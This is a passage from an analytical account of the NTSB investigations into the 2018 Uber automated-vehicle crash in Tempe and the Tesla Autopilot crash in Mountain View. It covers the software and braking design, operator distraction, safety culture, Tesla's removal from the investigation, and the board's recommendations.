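The NTSB established what the classifier did at each moment, but not why it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In the *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report in the docket, the investigator wrote that this was "because she was crossing" where there was no crosswalk. The board repeated this explanation in its final report, and Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quoted the docket's version. But as both NTSB documents describe the software, the lack of a crosswalk affected how it predicted a pedestrian's path, not how it chose a label. Elsewhere in the final report,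 the board says only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, although the company knew that people crossed roads like this one. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them.

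### A second without braking

Uber had limited the ADS's deceleration to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and the rate at which deceleration could build up (jerk) to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, it held off braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when action suppression began.

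If the ADS could then prevent the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

Uber told the board it had introduced the pause because it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The board accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with the rule against braking to soften an impact, which left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

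The limit on jerk also mattered because, at 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the ADS had started braking at once under that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph, a speed at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

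The board gave a simpler account of the braking in its preliminary report of May 2018. As METRO Magazine reported, the board relayed Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and said the software had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that such braking was needed. Headlines such as Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) followed. Eighteen months later, the board explained that the ADS could brake quite hard, but only within set limits and after a pause.

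### Volvo's own safeguards

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB), both of which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving, but Uber, with Volvo's cooperation, had set them to switch off whenever the ADS was on. The companies said their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. They also said the brake module could not choose between commands if Volvo's AEB and Uber's software both tried to brake. No federal standard required FCW or AEB, so switching them off did not break any rule.

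Both were real engineering problems, but the companies had solved them by December 2018, when Uber resumed testing. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should take priority.

Volvo simulated how its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking would have responded if they had been on. The simulations covered 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, with different speeds and angles. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 versions because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

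Volvo had an interest in a good result, and it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady pace. Its pedestrian braking was effective only up to 43 mph, and the car was traveling at 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact, just above that limit.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence. It re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 travelling at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The board concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

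Uber also ran a simulation, at the board's prompting, by feeding the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for jaywalkers. Uber reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted her path. It would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

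This result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled another unusual pedestrian, because Uber had revised it after studying this crash. But if Uber reported the result accurately, the sensors had gathered enough information for better software to have saved Herzberg's life.

### The operator's phone

Uber required operators to watch the road and the ADS with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But video from the inward-facing camera shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap before the crash.

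Vasquez told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Tempe police obtained records from the video services whose apps were on her phone. The records showed that a television programme was streaming to her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip.

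The camera did not show the phone during the drive, so the board had to infer what the operator was looking at. The inference is strong because, before leaving the garage, she had taken a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the console.

The board then worked out whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. It did not expect a driver to notice Herzberg as early as the radar did, because the car was then coming out of a curve, where drivers seldom look far outside their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time, but Vasquez did not look up until about one second before impact.

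Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much better lit than the video from the car's forward camera suggests. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards another officer, who was wearing dark clothes and holding a bicycle. The driver could see her from 637 feet away, but was going 5 mph and knew what to look for.

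### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat ready to take over driving while the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs and gave the remaining operator a tablet for entering notes more quickly. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

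The board pointed out that a lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to spot a hazard or remind her of her duties. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it hard for her to watch television.

Each car had an inward-facing camera that Uber could use to check what its operators were doing, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, Uber knew that phone use was a recurring problem, because its reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, although its stated penalty for using a phone while driving was dismissal.

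Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had completed the loop 73 times with the ADS on, had never been disciplined, and had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, held that responsibility alongside other duties. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the division had a technical team for system safety but no separate group responsible for the safety of the testing operation, including the people in the cars.

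### The case for "inadequate safety culture"

The board defined safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to managing safety. Investigators cannot observe most of these directly, so they examined Uber's written policies and whether the company followed them. They compared both with the four parts of a safety management system, a method for controlling risk that is well established in aviation.

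Safety policy, the first part, covers an organisation's rules and who is responsible for them. Uber had no overall plan and was lax about its existing rules. Its policy called for drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez had neither, even though a supervisor reached the scene soon after Herzberg's death. Risk management means identifying hazards and protecting against them, and Uber had not done enough about the foreseeable risk of jaywalkers. Safety assurance means checking that the protections work. Uber had cameras for this but made little use of them. Safety promotion covers training and communication. Uber put its phone policy in a general booklet and did not have operators sign for it separately.

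The board's main argument was that if a prototype is bound to fail sometimes, the danger of testing it depends on what else can prevent a crash. Uber had removed or weakened several of these safeguards. It switched off Volvo's braking because of the radar conflict, delayed the ADS's emergency braking because of false alarms, and took out the second operator so that it could run more cars. Each decision made the remaining operator more important to preventing a crash, but Uber barely monitored her.

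"Inadequate safety culture" may be just another name for these failures, since the board inferred the culture from the missing procedures and then cited it as their cause. Some of the evidence of a poor culture was also unrelated to the crash. Uber's failure to drug-test Vasquez cannot have contributed, because the board ruled out drugs as a factor in her driving.

But a company that does not enforce its drug policy may well neglect its phone policy too. The diagnosis also affects the remedy. Uber could have restored the second operator and changed nothing else, which would have left nobody responsible for considering the combined effect of the next set of changes.

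In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, accused Uber itself of automation complacency because it had dropped the second operator when everything seemed to be going well. Uber's safety record may have encouraged this complacency. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

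### Arizona and the six recommendations

Uber did not need Arizona's approval to test its cars, because a 2015 executive order allowed automated vehicles on the state's roads without an application. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, the governor signed a new order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement. Companies with an operator in the car only had to obey existing laws and regulations, so Uber filed nothing.

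The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But when the board adopted its report in November 2019, any other company could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. The board criticised the state for this and listed the state transportation department's "insufficient oversight" as a contributing factor in the crash.

It cited California and Pennsylvania as states that did more. California reviewed applications before issuing permits. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and its officials said the Tempe crash had influenced it considerably. Applying was voluntary in Pennsylvania, but all six companies testing there had applied, and each had to supply more information before it got a permit.

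The board acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether such rules made testing safer. A paper application probably wouldn't have exposed the problem in Tempe, either. Uber could truthfully have written that it banned phones, trained operators for at least three weeks and had a camera pointed at each of them. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask how often anyone watched the video.

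At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment describing how they dealt with 12 subjects, such as cybersecurity and data recording. Submission was voluntary, and NHTSA did not publish any evaluation of the reports. Sixteen companies had submitted one, whereas California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator. The board made six recommendations:

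| Number | Recipient | What the board asked for |
|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require anyone who tests or intends to test a developmental ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment report |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Set up a process for the ongoing evaluation of these reports, and determine whether the plans include appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the operator's engagement where there is an operator |
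| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require developers to submit an application for testing that, at a minimum, has a plan to manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators and sets out measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Establish a group of experts to evaluate the applications before the state grants a permit |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the Tempe crash and encourage them to adopt the measures in H-19-49 and H-19-50 |
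| H-19-52 | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Complete a safety management system for ADS testing that includes, at a minimum, safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion |

None of the six recommendations sets a standard for how well an automated driving system must recognise a pedestrian. The board said a standard measure of perception would be difficult to develop, so it asked regulators to review how a company manages its tests instead. This approach suits a prototype, since even a poor one can be tested safely if enough other safeguards protect the public. But reviewers then depend on the company to describe its practices accurately and to follow them.

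### Who comes first in the probable cause

The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal ...". The contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against operator complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The board also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The statement does not mention the software's failure to recognise Herzberg.

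The main criticism of this statement is that it blames an hourly worker ahead of the company that designed her job. The board's own findings support this criticism, since it wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, Uber should have expected it, and a test programme that relied on one person's unbroken attention was likely to fail eventually. Eleven of the board's 19 findings concern Uber, and only two concern Vasquez's conduct.

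Robert Sumwalt, the chairman, also emphasised the company's role. "Safety starts at the top," he said, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. He described the collision as the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. On that account, the probable cause is only the last link, and most of the chain falls under the contributing factors.

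In the board's defence, complacency does not fully explain what Vasquez did. The volunteers in the laboratory experiments were busy with tasks the researchers had given them, but Vasquez put the phone in place herself before she left the garage. She streamed a programme on it throughout the drive, against a rule she had been taught. The board called her 26.5-second glance "deliberate". An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

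This makes the probable cause defensible if the question is who was best placed to prevent the crash at the time. It is less useful for preventing future crashes, which the board seems to have recognised, since all six recommendations are addressed to organisations. The wording also follows the board's approach in Williston, where it treated the car's failure to detect a truck as a known limitation and focused on the people who should have compensated for it. The board departed from this approach in its Mountain View statement, three months after its Tempe statement.

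### The criminal case

Tempe police passed their findings to prosecutors in May 2018, according to Insurance Journal. The Yavapai County Attorney, who took over the decision on Uber from Maricopa County, announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In November 2019, Streetsblog California wrote that Uber was unlikely to be held accountable for its safety lapses.

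In August 2020, nine months after the board adopted its report, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no trial jury weighed her conduct against Uber's decisions.

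## Mountain View, California, 2018: a Tesla steered into a barrier

On the morning of 23 March 2018, five days after the crash in Tempe, Walter Huang dropped his son off at preschool and headed to work in a 2017 Tesla Model X. He was a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed on US Highway 101 in Mountain View when the car left its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The impact tore off the front of the car and spun it into the next lane, where two other cars struck it. Bystanders pulled Huang out before fire engulfed the car, but he died in hospital that afternoon.

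The NTSB learned of the crash the same day and at first sent two investigators to look into the battery fire. It later widened the investigation to cover Autopilot, the driver and the road, and adopted its report on 25 February 2020.

### The last ten seconds

Huang was in the second lane from the left, which continued along US-101. The leftmost lane was an exit to State Route 85. A gore, a triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, separated the two lanes as they diverged. It began about 630 feet before the barrier and widened to 17.5 feet at the barrier.

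Unlike the Tesla in the Williston crash, this one had a standard event data recorder, but the recorder contained no Autopilot data. Investigators took the impact speed from the recorder and the other vehicle data from the Carlog, Tesla's own continuous log, which gave one set of readings per second. The distances below are approximate because the NTSB calculated them from the logged speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to barrier (feet) | Speed (mph) | Gap to the car ahead (feet) | Steering wheel angle |
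|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 938 | 65.7 | 84 | 1.3° left |
| 8.9 | 842 | 64.6 | 82 | 0.8° left |
| 7.9 | 748 | 64.3 | 84 | 0.3° left |
| 6.9 | 654 | 64.2 | 84 | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 | 560 | 64.1 | 82 | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 466 | 63.1 | 80 | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 375 | 61.9 | No car detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 | 284 | 62.4 | No car detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 190 | 65.3 | No car detected | 1.0° right |
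| 0.9 | 92 | 68.4 | No car detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 0 | 70.8 | – | – |

At 5.9 seconds before the crash, Autosteer turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore. Two seconds later the car was in the middle of the gore, heading for the barrier, and began to speed up.

The Tesla sped up because its cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead. The system holds the speed the driver has set unless it detects a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, in which case it slows down and keeps a chosen gap. Huang had set 75 mph, 10 mph over the limit, and the shortest gap available, about 0.9 seconds. A saloon car ahead had been holding him to about 64 mph. A dashcam in an oncoming vehicle recorded the saloon continuing in its own lane when the Tesla moved left. The cruise control then accelerated towards 75 mph. By the time of the impact, the car had about 30% more kinetic energy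 than when it stopped detecting the saloon.

Tesla's manual warned owners that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary object if the vehicle they were following moved out of the way, especially above 50 mph. In this crash, the Tesla moved out from behind the vehicle ahead, and the cruise control likewise did not brake for the barrier.

The car's forward collision warning gave no alert, and its automatic emergency braking did not activate. Both systems were designed to respond to vehicles in the same lane. The board wrote that they "were not designed to, and did not" detect the barrier, much as it had written about the truck at Williston. The Model X had met NHTSA's criteria for such systems, but NHTSA tested them only at up to 45 mph and only with targets shaped like vehicles.

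Huang did not brake or steer back into his lane, although an attentive driver would have had time to prevent the crash by doing either. Based on the logged speeds, if he had noticed the car steering left 5.9 seconds before impact, taken two seconds to react and then braked at 0.7 g, he would have stopped with about 190 feet to spare. If he had noticed only 3.9 seconds before impact, he would still have hit the barrier, but at about 17 mph.

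### Why Autosteer turned left

The board could not determine exactly why Autosteer turned into the gore. Its investigators drove through the site four days after the crash, at about the same time of day, and found that the line between Huang's lane and the gore had faded badly along the first half of the gore. The line on the far side, next to the exit lane, was clearer.

Tesla's engineers told the board that Autosteer had probably lost the lane briefly, detected a stronger line to the left, or both. If the software mistook the exit lane's line for the left edge of Huang's lane, it would have steered into the gore to stay centered.

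Bright sunlight may also have contributed to the crash. The sun was about 6 degrees to the left of the car's heading. Investigators found that it caused only minor glare for a human driver, but they could not tell how it had affected the camera. Video from the car might have helped, but NTSB investigator Don Karol told the board that none was available because the crash had heavily damaged the car's computer, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper.

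The board blamed "limitations of the Tesla Autopilot vision system's processing software" but did not explain how the software failed. It had good evidence of a software failure, since the car left a lane whose markings people could still make out, but its only explanation of the mechanism was an educated guess from Tesla, which wrote the software.

Tesla had already released a new version of the vision software, designed in part to recognise faded lane markings better. Between 14 March and the crash, Tesla tried 13 times to send the update to Huang's car, but the wireless connection was too poor. Nobody knows whether the update would have kept the car in its lane.

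### The game and the earlier swerves

Police found two phones at the scene, both of which Apple had supplied to Huang. Diagnostic logs from his work phone showed that a strategy game was open in the foreground when the car crashed. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020) identifies the game as *Three Kingdoms*. In the last 11.5 minutes of the drive, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, about what an online game needs. It had used less than one kilobyte a minute overnight. The game had also been active on each of the previous four mornings while Huang commuted with Autopilot on.

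Huang's wife told investigators that he loved playing games on his phone but never did so while driving. The logs are strong evidence that he did, though they cannot show whether he was holding the phone in the last few seconds. The board therefore called the game the "likely" distraction. It also relied on the fact that he did nothing for almost six seconds, with traffic cones, a fallen barricade and a concrete wall in plain view.

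Autopilot was on for the final 18 minutes 55 seconds of the drive. It gave Huang two visual warnings to put his hands on the wheel, one followed by a chime, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. It gave no further warnings, although it detected no force on the wheel for 43% of the last minute, including the last six seconds. On this kind of road, at this speed and behind another car, a driver could go three minutes without applying force to the wheel before the first warning.

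Autopilot detected Huang's hands on the wheel for about two-thirds of the time it was on, compared with 1% for the driver at Williston, so by its measure Huang was far more attentive. If he spent much of that time playing a game, detecting hands on the wheel is a very poor way to tell whether the driver is watching the road. The board had said this about torque sensing in 2017, and this crash is better evidence for it than Williston was.

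Huang also knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. On 19 March, four days before he died, he texted a friend in Chinese that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" where Route 85 splits off. His family said this had happened many times.

Investigators checked this against 15 days of his morning commutes in the Carlog. The log had no location data, so they worked out roughly where he was from his routine. They found two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times Autosteer turned left, and Huang, whose hands were on the wheel, steered back within two seconds. (He had also complained to a Tesla service centre in early March, but the service record mentions only a navigation fault that stopped the cruise control from working.)

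Huang did not trust Autopilot blindly at this junction, since he had warned a friend about it that week. This makes the board's word for his state of mind, "overreliance", a little awkward. But people can know a machine is fallible and still stop watching it, as the volunteers in the 1993 laboratory experiment did.

The earlier swerves also weaken a claim Tesla made four days after the crash. According to Electrek, the company said its customers had driven this stretch on Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015 without any accident it knew of. But a count of accidents leaves out failures that drivers correct, and Huang had corrected his car at least twice when it swerved there in the month before the crash.

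### The crushed attenuator

A crash attenuator normally shielded the end of the barrier. This steel cushion folds up when a car hits it, slowing the car over a longer distance. A Toyota Prius had crushed the attenuator on 12 March, 11 days before Huang's crash.

The California Highway Patrol responded to the Prius crash but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state's transportation department, as it should have. Caltrans workers noticed the damage on 20 March. The department had to find a new attenuator and its crews were on storm patrol, so it put out cones and a plastic barricade in the meantime. It replaced the attenuator on 26 March, three days after Huang died.

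The board concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. It relied partly on crash tests at about 60 mph, in which a working unit kept the forces on the occupant within survivable limits. Huang hit the barrier at 71 mph, with about 40% more energy, so the tests alone don't show whether he would have survived. The Prius crash is better evidence, because its driver hit the same attenuator at more than 75 mph and survived. A Prius is much lighter than a Model X, but the comparison still makes the board's conclusion reasonable.

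Human drivers had also crashed at this spot. Vehicles had damaged the attenuator at least 12 times since 2006, and one crash in 2015 was fatal. In that crash too, an earlier collision had already disabled the attenuator. In August 2019, before it finished the Mountain View report, the board asked California's transportation agency to guarantee timely repairs (H-19-13). By December, Caltrans was arranging for contractors who could make repairs within 48 hours.

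### Tesla's removal from the investigation

Tesla joined the investigation as a party, and its representative signed the usual agreement not to release investigative information without the board's approval. The company began publishing its own account almost at once.

In its first post, on 27 March, Tesla said it had not yet recovered the car's logs and blamed the missing attenuator for the severity of the crash, KQED reported. The board reached much the same conclusion about the attenuator two years later. Tesla also said it would share nothing more until the investigation was over.

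Tesla posted again three days later, confirming that Autopilot had been on and saying that Huang had received "several visual and one audible hands-on warning earlier in the drive". It added that the car had not detected his hands for six seconds before the collision, and that his view had been clear for about five seconds and 150 metres, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

Most of these figures agree with the Carlog. But Tesla left out that the last warning came more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane. Readers of the post would probably have thought that the driver ignored warnings while his car drifted toward the barrier.

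Fortune's timeline of the dispute, *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), reports that an NTSB spokesman said on 1 April that the agency was unhappy that Tesla had released investigative information. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter the next day that NHTSA regulated cars and the NTSB was only "an advisory body". He said Tesla would always immediately release critical crash data affecting public safety, and that doing otherwise would be unsafe.

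Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called Musk on 6 April. According to Sumwalt's letter to Musk six days later, published by the NTSB (2018), he explained the rules and said the board typically removed parties who broke them. Musk said Tesla would like to remain a party.

On 10 April, Tesla said in another statement that Huang had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that exact location, and that the crash could have happened only if he "was not paying attention to the road". Tesla also denied any moral or legal liability, arguing that liability requires a broken promise and that it had broken none.

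Sumwalt called Musk again on 11 April to tell him that the board had revoked Tesla's party status. In his letter, he described the statement as incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause of the crash. Musk apparently took the news badly. At the board's meeting on the Uber crash in November 2019, Sumwalt praised Uber's openness and said that its chief executive "did not hang up on me", an apparent reference to Musk.

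Tesla, however, said it had left voluntarily. Late on 11 April it announced that it was withdrawing because the agreement barred it from releasing information about Autopilot, a rule it said harmed public safety (Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* quotes the statement). The next day it accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety and of releasing partial information itself. It said it would complain to Congress and file a freedom of information request.

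The board's account of Tesla's exit from the investigation is more convincing, because Musk had asked just five days earlier for Tesla to stay in. Korosec (2018) also reported, in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, that Tesla "withdrew" to pre-empt its removal.

Tesla had a serious argument about delay. The investigation took 23 months, and a company that learns something in the first week that could save a life should not have to wait for a report to share it. But the agreement only required Tesla to get the board's approval before releasing information, and Tesla's statements contained little that would have helped another driver. Tesla told owners that Huang had not been watching the road, when the most useful thing it could have told them was that Autopilot might steer into the gap at a motorway exit.

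In *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2018) criticised Tesla for blaming the driver and the crash attenuator while praising Autopilot. He asked the company for more introspection, credibility and nuance.

### What Tesla's lawyers told the board

Once removed as a party, Tesla lost its early access to the board's evidence in this case. It remained a party to two other NTSB investigations, into a crash near Culver City and a battery fire in Lake Forest, both in California. The NTSB said in its news release, reproduced by AutoConnectedCar (2018), that it still expected Tesla to answer requests for data.

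The office of Tesla's general counsel answered investigators' technical questions for the rest of the investigation. Tesla provided details of its alert timings and software updates, along with its engineers' explanation of the steering. Investigators also asked whether diagonal stripes painted across the gore would have helped. Tesla said they would have made no difference with the software Huang had, but might help later versions tell a gore from a lane.

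The board asked Tesla for any studies or reviews of drivers' habits when Autopilot was on. Tesla's lawyer replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits", and said the company relied on engineering experience, customer complaints, social media and similar sources, which the lawyer called subjective and anecdotal.

Tesla had the data for such a study. After the Williston crash, it was able to report what share of one owner's mileage was on Autopilot. In December 2019, according to The Nation Thailand, it sent Senator Edward Markey figures that it said showed Autopilot users were much less likely to crash. So either Tesla had counted crashes without studying driver behavior, or the lawyer read the question very narrowly. If the reply was accurate, Tesla had no systematic evidence that its hands-on-wheel warnings kept people attentive, though its case for Autopilot's safety depended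 on drivers paying attention.

Tesla's loss of party status changed less than its public quarrel with the NTSB suggested. The board still needed Tesla to explain its software, and Tesla still had reason to cooperate with an agency that could subpoena it. The remaining parties were Caltrans and the California Highway Patrol, both of which the board later criticised.

### Autopilot in the probable cause

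The board determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations", together with the driver's lack of response. It attributed this to distraction, likely from the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor, and separately found that the damaged attenuator made Huang's injuries worse.

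At Williston, Autopilot's design was only a contributing factor. Here the statement begins with something Autopilot did.

The facts of the two crashes explain much of the difference. At Williston, a truck driver created the danger by crossing the Tesla's path, and Autopilot failed to respond. At Mountain View, nobody else was involved until after the impact. Huang's car was safely in its lane until Autosteer turned the wheel, and the board could hardly leave that out of its description of the crash.

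In its probable cause statement, the board left out the system's failure to recognise what was ahead, as it had in the Williston and Tempe statements. It named the automation as a cause only when the automation steered the car into danger.

That distinction is understandable but hard to defend on engineering grounds, because misreading a lane line and misreading a trailer are both failures to interpret the scene ahead. It still matters to the driver, because a car that steers towards a barrier creates a new hazard, while one that fails to brake for a truck leaves him with a hazard he would have faced anyway.

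Tesla's main defence was that it had warned people. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features, and the company described Autosteer as a "Beta" to encourage vigilance. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, said at the public meeting that "we warned you" is not a robust safety mechanism, because someone will foreseeably get into trouble if a company sells a safety-critical system with known bugs.

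Tesla updated the software in June 2018, after the crash. The system now gave a visual alert when it had detected no hands on the wheel for 60 seconds at 25 mph, or for 10 seconds at 90 mph. That would not have helped Huang, whose hands had been undetected for only about six seconds. The update also added an immediate alert if the system detected unusual lane lines while it detected no hands, which might have helped him. It added hard braking for some unidentified objects, up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. The board did not know how reliably the new software would detect worn or unusual lane markings.

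### The dispute over NHTSA's defect inquiry

The board was harsher on NHTSA than on Tesla. It went back to PE16-007, the preliminary defect investigation that NHTSA had opened in June 2016 because of the Williston crash and closed in January 2017 without finding a defect. The board concluded that NHTSA had failed to investigate Autopilot's design thoroughly, for three reasons:

- NHTSA described how Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel, but did not evaluate whether the alerts kept drivers engaged.
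- It looked at the steps Tesla had taken against misuse, but did not measure how much drivers were actually misusing the system.
- It described the roads for which Tesla intended Autopilot, but did not analyse what would happen if drivers went on using it elsewhere.

The board pointed out that Tesla's historical Carlogs could have helped with the last two questions, but NHTSA had not reviewed them.

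The board could base this criticism on NHTSA's own enforcement guidance from 2016, in which NHTSA had said that a semi-autonomous system might pose an unreasonable risk if it failed to allow for a distracted driver who had to retake control. The guidance also called for a forward-looking analysis, meaning that NHTSA should try to prevent injuries from a defect instead of waiting for them. The board thought that PE16-007 was the obvious place to apply this test and that NHTSA had not done so.

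NHTSA's approach reflected Department of Transportation policy, which in 2018 was to remove barriers and issue voluntary guidance because the department thought regulation could stifle innovation. NHTSA told the board it would act if it identified a pattern of safety defects, or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. It had kept the right to reopen the matter, and said in its closing report that driver misuse was an emerging issue it would continue to study. By early 2020 it had begun special investigations of 14 Tesla crashes involving Autopilot.

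This position has some merit. A binding rule written in 2017 might have required better torque sensors just as cameras that monitor the driver's eyes were arriving. To find a defect, NHTSA also needs a standard of comparison, and it had found that no manufacturer had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic. Its review of dozens of Autopilot crashes suggested that many involved speeding, distraction or "mode confusion", in which it is unclear whether the driver or the car is in control.

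But that last finding supports the board. If many Autopilot drivers were distracted or confused about who was driving, the natural next question was whether the system's design made this more likely. A regulator that relies on enforcement instead of rules also has to enforce well. The board called NHTSA's approach "misguided" because it "essentially relies on waiting for problems to occur". When the report came out, NHTSA said it was reviewing the findings and had long recommended suitable ways for vehicles to interact with their drivers.

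### The nine recommendations

| Number | Recipient | What the board asked for |
|---|---|---|
| H-20-1 | NHTSA | Expand the crash-avoidance tests in its New Car Assessment Program to include common obstacles, such as roadside safety hardware and crossing vehicles |
| H-20-2 | NHTSA | Evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, foreseeable misuse by drivers and its use outside the intended conditions pose an unreasonable risk to safety; if there are defects, use enforcement powers to make Tesla correct them |
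| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars that minimise disengagement, prevent automation complacency and account for foreseeable misuse |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Once those standards exist, require driver monitoring that meets them in all new passenger vehicles with Level 2 automation |
| H-20-5 | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator | Revise its distracted-driving initiatives to make employers more aware that they need a strong policy against using phones and other devices while driving |
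| H-20-6 | OSHA | Make more use of employers' general legal duty to provide a safe workplace against those that fail to address distracted driving |
| H-20-7 | SAE International | Work with NHTSA on the standards in H-20-3 |
| H-20-8 | Apple, Google, HTC, Lenovo, LG, Motorola, Nokia, Samsung and Sony | Develop a lock that automatically disables distracting functions when a vehicle is moving but allows emergency use; make it the default on new devices and add it to existing ones through major updates |
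| H-20-9 | Apple | Ban non-emergency use of portable devices while driving by employees and contractors who are in company vehicles, using company devices or communicating about work |

The board addressed none of its nine new recommendations to Tesla. Instead, it repeated its two requests from 2017, that the company limit where Autopilot works and monitor drivers better. Sumwalt told the meeting that Tesla had not answered those requests in 881 days. The board addressed H-20-2 to the agency that could compel Tesla to act.

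Four of the recommendations are about phones. The argument for H-20-8 is that too few people use voluntary features. Apple introduced "Do Not Disturb While Driving" in 2017, but an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey found that only about one in five iPhone owners had set it to switch on automatically. Apple had also held a patent since 2014 on a device that would lock a driver's phone, in which it wrote that law enforcement was unlikely to have much effect on texting while driving.

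The difficulty is that a phone in a moving car may belong to a passenger. The board mentioned possible solutions, such as a quick puzzle that only a passenger could solve, but it did not show that any worked well enough to be the default on every phone in the country.

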